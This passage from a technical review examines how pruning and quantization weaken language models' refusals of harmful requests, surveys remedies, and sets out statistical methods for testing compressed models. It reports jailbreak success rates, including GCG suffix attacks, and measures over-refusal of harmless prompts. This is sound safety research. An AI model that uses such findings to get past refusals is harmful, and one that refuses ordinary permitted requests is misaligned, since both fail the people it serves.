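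General damage doesn't fully explain the differences in safety. The SparseGPT version of Qwen2.5-VL was much safer than the Wanda version despite being slightly less useful, and the 2:4 version of Qwen2-VL was much less useful than the unstructured one but about equally safe. None of these studies isolated the effect of the pattern, which would require comparing a 2:4 model with an unstructured model pruned further, until both had the same ability. If the 2:4 model still refused less, that would be good evidence that the pattern harms refusals in particular.

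A pruned model's loss of general ability can also distort the results, in a direction that depends on the measure. Li and colleagues counted unsafe answers, and a badly damaged model may give fewer of those because it can't answer well. That could have hidden some loss of safety in the 2:4 version of Qwen2-VL. Wei and colleagues, like Chhabra and Khalili, looked for refusal phrases instead, so a damaged model that writes nonsense appears more vulnerable. Such nonsense may account for part of the 60% success rate against the magnitude-pruned Llama-2.

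The 2:4 pattern always removes at least half the weights, while unstructured pruning can remove any fraction. Hasan and colleagues found that Llama-2 Chat resisted jailbreaks better after light pruning, somewhere between 10 and 30% sparsity. Because the model's scores on ordinary tests had held up, they attribute the gain to a regularizing effect, meaning that pruning made its behaviour less sensitive to irrelevant details. A 2:4 model is always sparser than that range, so comparing it with a lightly pruned model confuses the effect of the pattern with the effect of removing more weights.

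That second effect can be large. With unstructured pruning by Wanda, Qwen2-VL gave 10.7% unsafe answers at 40% sparsity, 22.2% at 50% and 27.1% at 60%, compared with 6.8% when dense. Going from 40% to 50% raised the unsafe rate about three times as much as removing the first 40%. An engineer using unstructured pruning can stop at 40%, but 2:4 removes 50%, so it could be riskier in practice even if the pattern itself does no harm. SpenseGPT's partly dense matrices could help separate the two effects, since they use the 2:4 pattern but remove only 25% of the MLP weights. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether those models still refuse harmful requests.

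## Keeping refusals intact when compressing

Ordinary calibration text contains few refusals, so one remedy is to add harmful requests paired with refusals before compressing. This takes little extra compute and does not change the compressed model's size or speed. Other remedies protect particular weights during compression or retrain the model afterwards. Researchers have tried most of these remedies on only one or two of the four compression methods, often without checking whether the model also refuses harmless requests more often.

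### Refusals in the calibration data

Chhabra and Khalili ran the most direct test. They pruned two Llama chat models with Wanda and found that calibrating on refusals instead of ordinary instructions made the pruned models more resistant to attack suffixes. Calibrating on refusals also helped against an attacker who changes how the model picks its tokens and samples five answers per request. Without the usual chat formatting, this attack succeeded 27% of the time on dense Llama-2, 32% after ordinary calibration and 26% after calibration on refusals. On Llama-3, the rates were 5%, 12% and 8%.

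Models pruned with refusal data were only slightly less accurate than those pruned with ordinary instructions. Their average accuracy on five ordinary tests was 1.7 points lower for Llama-2 and 0.3 points lower for Llama-3. But Chhabra and Khalili didn't report how many harmless requests the pruned models refused, and they never mixed the two kinds of data. A mixture seems the sensible choice, since users mostly send harmless requests, but these results don't show what proportions to use.

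*Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining* (2026) varied the number of calibration samples from 2 to 512 when pruning Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model. Safety peaked at around 64 samples and then slowly declined as more were added.

The evidence for layer pruning is only indirect. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed 12.5 to 25% of the layers from four chat models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. They chose the layers by Block Influence on 126 examples, 21 of which came from a set that mixed harmful requests with harmless ones. The models refused 66 to 97% of unsafe prompts before pruning, but only 29 to 51% afterward. The team didn't repeat the pruning without those 21 examples, so the examples may have helped a little, but they clearly weren't enough to keep refusals intact. A layer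 with a low Block Influence score could still make a small change that is essential for refusing.

### Protecting weights and channels during pruning

A more targeted approach scores every weight twice, once for ordinary tasks and once for refusals. Li and colleagues first prune by the ordinary scores, then restore weights that rank high for refusals and fell just below the cutoff for ordinary tasks, so the restored weights are useful for both. They tested this on vision-language models, with unstructured and 2:4 pruning. In a 2:4 matrix, restoring a weight puts a third non-zero value in its group of four, so the engineer has to remove another one to keep the format.

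Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning (AAPP), from November 2025, selects what to protect while the model is running. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* describes it as an extension of Probe Pruning, which removes channels. A channel here is a matrix column, which holds all the weights that multiply one input. AAPP prunes channels in the last matrix of each attention and MLP block, except in the first six layers and the last three.

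Beforehand, the engineer records how active each channel is on general text, on harmless prompts and on harmful ones. When new prompts arrive, the software runs a few of their tokens ahead through the next layers. It converts the channel activity into shares $p_c$ that add up to 1 and compares them with the stored shares $q_c$:

$$D_{\text{harm}} = \sum_c p_c \log\frac{p_c}{q_c^{\text{harm}}}, \qquad D_{\text{safe}} = \sum_c p_c \log\frac{p_c}{q_c^{\text{safe}}}$$

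A smaller $D$ means a closer match. Suppose there are two channels with shares of 0.7 and 0.3. If the stored shares are 0.8 and 0.2 for harmful prompts and 0.4 and 0.6 for harmless ones, then $D_{\text{harm}}$ is 0.03 and $D_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.18, so the prompt looks harmful. (The paper's printed rule has the inequality the other way round, which contradicts its own description and is probably a slip.)

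At a pruning ratio of 30%, the method keeps 70 of every 100 channels in the matrices it prunes. If the prompt looks harmless, it chooses all 70 by the usual scores. If the prompt looks harmful, it first keeps the 30 channels that were most active on harmful prompts, then chooses the other 40 by the usual scores.

The tests used jailbreak-style prompts from WildJailbreak. At the 30% pruning ratio, Llama-2-7B Chat refused 57% of them with AAPP, 38% with ordinary Probe Pruning and 32% with random pruning. AAPP's relative gain over Probe Pruning was therefore 50% for this model, compared with 13% for Gemma-3-12B and 37% for a third model, which is labelled Llama-2 again in the text but must be Qwen2.5-14B. The 50% improvement claimed in the abstract is the best of these three results.

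How much AAPP increases over-refusal is unknown, because the paper doesn't report a separate refusal rate for harmless prompts. It does report how often the pruned model made the same decision as the dense one, which rose from 62% to 74% on Llama-2 and from 82% to 86% on Qwen. A model that refused everything would probably have agreed less often, so at least some of the extra refusals seem correct. The exact size of the gain on Llama-2 is uncertain, because the share of prompts the model wrongly accepted falls from 31% to 25% in the paper's table but from 35% to 22% in its text.

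Probe Pruning chooses channels for a whole batch, which may be another weakness. One harmful request among 19 harmless ones might not change the batch's average activity enough to trigger the protection, and the paper doesn't report how mixed batches behave.

### A lesson from preserving truthfulness

Fu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*, tried to preserve a different property, which is how well a small classifier can tell from a model's activations whether a statement is true. The classifier becomes less accurate after Wanda removes half the weights. The team measured how clearly each layer of Llama-3.1-8B separated true statements from false ones, then pruned the layers with the clearest separation less and the others more, keeping the overall sparsity at 50%.

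Setting each layer's sparsity by how well it separated the statements made the classifier worse than pruning every layer equally. The middle layers separated the statements best, so the early layers lost more weights, including some important ones. The final method, TPLO, sets the sparsity of the first ten layers by how many unusually important weights each contains, and uses the separation measure for the rest. The team also added questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, to the calibration data. With both changes, the classifier reached 88% accuracy at 50% sparsity.

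Fu and colleagues didn't test refusals, but their failed first attempt suggests that sparing the layers that best separate harmful from harmless requests could also fail, because the weights removed elsewhere to compensate may matter just as much. The method also doesn't transfer directly to 2:4 sparsity, which removes half the weights from every layer it prunes.

### Safety-aware quantization

The simplest way to protect the weights that matter most for safety is to leave them unrounded. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) applies AWQ but keeps the 60% of weights most important for safety at 16 bits. The protected models resisted harmful instructions better than ordinary AWQ models, and often better than the original models.

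But the protection uses up much of the memory saving. If 60% of the weights stay at 16 bits and the rest take 4, the average is 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, before counting the space needed to record which weights are protected. Storing all weights in 8 bits takes less space, and in *UNICOMP* it barely changed how often Llama and Qwen refused plain harmful requests. The same paper tries protecting 40% and 20% of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B. Only the 20% version, at 6.4 bits per weight, would be smaller than an 8-bit model.

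Another approach changes what the quantization method aims for. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, a different team from the one behind PuDDing, quantize both weights and activations to 4 bits. Their method, CAQ, adjusts the rescaling and rotation before rounding so as to minimise

$$L = \text{KL}(p_{\text{chat}} \,\|\, p_{\text{quant}}) - 0.75\,\text{KL}(p_{\text{base}} \,\|\, p_{\text{quant}})$$

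KL is the same measure of mismatch as $D$ above, applied to predictions of the next token. The first term pulls the quantized model towards the chat model on the 500 tokens to which the chat model gives the highest probability. The second term pushes it away from the base model, which never had safety training, on the 500 tokens where the chat and base models' predictions differ most.

CAQ needs no harmful prompts. It took 26 minutes to optimize Llama-2-7B, compared with 22 for OSTQuant, the method it builds on. CAQ raised SafetyBench accuracy from 57.5% to 60.1% on Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 62.6% before quantization. The gains on Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-7B were less than one point.

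CAQ may protect refusals, but its SafetyBench result is only weak evidence that it does. SafetyBench tests whether a model picks the right answers to questions about safety, not whether it refuses, and Llama's base model scores 50.3% without any safety training. In addition, the calibration text was ordinary Wikipedia articles, where most differences between a chat model and its base model have nothing to do with refusing.

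*Q-realign* (2026) does use harmful prompts. During quantization, it reproduces the original activations for harmless prompts and pushes the activations for harmful prompts further away from those for harmless ones. Clear separation may not be enough to preserve refusals. When Azizi and colleagues ran looped models at reduced depth, the models often failed to refuse even though a classifier could still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly.

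In their study of mixed precision, Lu and colleagues combine several quantized models without changing any of them. Versions of one Llama-2 model at different precisions answer the same question, and the software discards replies without a usable answer and chooses the majority answer from the rest. This raised trustworthiness scores by up to 5.8%, but running several versions uses memory and time that quantization had saved. The method is also poorly suited to harmful requests, because the filter treats a refusal as a missing answer and could discard the reply that a developer wants.

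### Retraining after compression

*Q-resafe* (2025) retrains an already quantized model. It uses preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, changes only the weights that matter most for safety, and stores the changes in the same low-bit format as the other weights. Wee and colleagues object that this requires extra curated data.

Dhoka and colleagues tested brief retraining after layer pruning. They used about a million tokens, divided equally among six kinds of example. One kind mixed harmful requests with harmless instructions. The dense model generated the target answers, so the retraining didn't require the developer's safety data. Much of the work ran on laptop GPUs with 8 GB of memory.

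The retraining brought all four models back to within 4% of their dense versions on a combined score for refusing unsafe prompts and answering harmless ones. Maths performance recovered to only 15 to 38% of its original level. In these small models, refusals were evidently much easier to restore than mathematical ability.

The combined score hides large differences, however:

| Model | Refusals, unsafe prompts | Refusals, harmless prompts | Refusal gap |
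|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, dense | 97% | 51% | 0.46 |
| Pruned and retrained, equal shares | about 99% | 59% | about 0.40 |
| Pruned and retrained, no safety examples | 50% | 6% | 0.44 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, pruned and retrained, equal shares | 75% | 21% | 0.54 |
| Pruned and retrained, another mixture | 43% | 8% | 0.35 |

*The 99% follows from the published combined score.*

Dense Qwen refused half of the harmless prompts, and retraining the pruned model on its answers reproduced that fault. Without safety examples, the pruned Qwen answered nearly all the harmless prompts but also half of the unsafe ones, so the gap between its refusal rates on unsafe and harmless prompts was almost the same. Retraining on the original model's answers is therefore a good repair only if the original refuses the right prompts. Dhoka and colleagues didn't check whether the answers to unsafe prompts gave real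 help.

An engineer who retrains a model with unstructured or 2:4 sparsity has to keep the removed weights at zero, or the model loses its sparse format.

### Pruning "unsafe tickets"

Pruning can also be a safety measure. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) look for weights that are much more active when a model writes unsafe answers than when it writes safe ones. They collect both kinds of answer from the model, compute Wanda scores on the answers alone, and divide each weight's unsafe score by its safe score. They then remove 10% of the weights from the matrix with the highest total, recompute the scores, and repeat until 3% of the model's weights are gone. The best version compares several possible sequences of removals.

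| Model | Unsafe answers | Refusals of harmless prompts | Usefulness, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, dense | 22.8% | 22.7% | 8.07 |
| 3% removed evenly, in one pass | 11.2% | 36.3% | 2.70 |
| 3% removed step by step, best version | 1.17% | 46.0% | 7.13 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 20.7% | 21.0% | 8.13 |
| 3% removed, best version | 3.83% | 41.0% | 7.13 |
| Mistral-Small, 23B, dense | 15.8% | 16.3% | 8.90 |
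| 3% removed, best version | 3.83% | 24.3% | 8.06 |

The drop in unsafe answers is too large to be due to chance. On Mistral-7B, the 95% interval for the rate of unsafe answers was 18.0 to 27.8% before pruning and 0.33 to 2.33% after. Jailbreaks also worked less often. The success rate of GCG, the automated suffix attack, fell from 53% to 18%.

Mistral-7B lost almost a point of usefulness and refused twice as many harmless prompts, which is hard to reconcile with Si and colleagues' claim that the loss of general performance is negligible. Over-refusal rose less in the larger Mistral-Small.

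These results are very little help in judging pruning for size. Wanda normally removes half the weights because they matter little on ordinary text, while Si and colleagues remove 3% because they matter for harmful answers. When Wei and colleagues removed a similar share of Llama-2's weights, chosen because they mattered for refusing, nearly all harmful requests succeeded. We therefore can't tell from the level of sparsity alone whether pruning will make a model more or less safe.

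Removing 3% of the weights also doesn't make a model smaller or faster. With a bitmap to mark which weights remain, the file would take 0.97 × 16 + 1 = 16.5 bits per original weight, slightly more than the dense model's 16, and Si and colleagues measured practically unchanged running times. An engineer who wants a smaller model still has to compress it another way, as Si and colleagues did in their 8-bit test.

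### Where the evidence has gaps

| Remedy | Unstructured | N:M | Layer pruning | Quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals in the calibration data | Yes | No | Some included, but no comparison | No |
| Restoring safety-related weights | Yes | 2:4 | No | No |
| AAPP | No | No | No | No |
| TPLO | Yes, for truthfulness | No | No | No |
| Keeping critical weights at 16 bits | No | No | No | AWQ |
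| CAQ | No | No | No | 4-bit weights and activations |
| *Q-realign* | No | No | No | Yes |
| Voting across precisions | No | No | No | Yes, but not for refusals |
| Refusal-direction repair | Yes | No | No | No |
| Retraining with safety examples | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Removing unsafe tickets | No | No | No | 8-bit |

*Tests in the studies described here. AAPP removes channels at run time, which is none of the four methods.*

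The 2:4 pattern is the least studied, although it caused the largest loss of refusals in Llama-3.1-8B. Calibrating a 2:4 model on a mixture of refusals and ordinary text would be easy to test, since Wanda and SparseGPT can calibrate on any text.

### Testing a compressed model before release

An engineer should test the exact file that users will download, with the same program, chat formatting and system prompt they will use. Results from one 4-bit version of a model may not hold for another. Any retraining or repair has to come before the final test.

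The test needs harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them. XSTest has 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts of this kind. None of the test prompts should appear in the calibration or retraining data. A good way to report the results is to follow *RISA* (2026), a study of over-refusal, which runs the original and modified models on the same prompts and gives separate refusal rates for harmful and harmless ones.

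*Imprint Reader* (2026) sorts answers to harmful prompts into refusals, non-refusals and garbled text. The engineer should also count garbled answers separately instead of dropping them, so that both models are compared on the same prompts.

The engineer should also check the labels by hand. Dhoka and colleagues searched the start of each answer for 27 refusal phrases and at first missed Llama's refusals because the model wrote curly apostrophes. After they fixed this, the labels matched one author's judgment on 92% of 240 answers, which the author judged without knowing which model had written them.

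Suppose the dense model refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts and 5 of 100 harmless ones, while the compressed model refuses 82 and 5. The compressed model's gap is 0.77, with a 95% margin of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{100} + \frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{100}} \approx 0.09,$$

so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.68 to 0.86. That range includes the dense model's 0.85. Reducing the margin to 0.03 would take more than 800 prompts of each kind. This formula also fails at the extremes. If a model refuses all 100 harmful prompts, the formula gives a margin of zero, although the true failure rate could still be about 3%.

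Comparing the two models prompt by prompt gets more out of the same data. The harmful prompts might divide like this:

| | Compressed model refuses | Compressed model doesn't refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model refuses | 81 | 9 |
| Dense model doesn't refuse | 1 | 9 |

Only the ten prompts on which the models differ carry information about the change. If $l$ prompts lose their refusal and $g$ gain one, out of $n$, the change and its margin are

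$$\frac{g-l}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{l+g-\frac{(l-g)^2}{n}} = -0.08 \pm 0.06.$$

Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated would give −0.08 ± 0.10, which could be chance. If two harmless prompts also gained a refusal and two lost one, the change in the gap would be −0.08 ± 0.07, a range that still narrowly excludes zero. When a model's answers vary randomly, the engineer should collect several per prompt and average them before comparing, because answers to the same prompt are not independent tests.

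The same table also shows changes that cancel out in the overall refusal rate. If 18 prompts had lost their refusal and 10 had gained one, the rate would again have dropped by eight points, but the compressed model would have answered twice as many requests that the original refused. The engineer can read these answers one by one to see whether they give real help or only something vague and useless.
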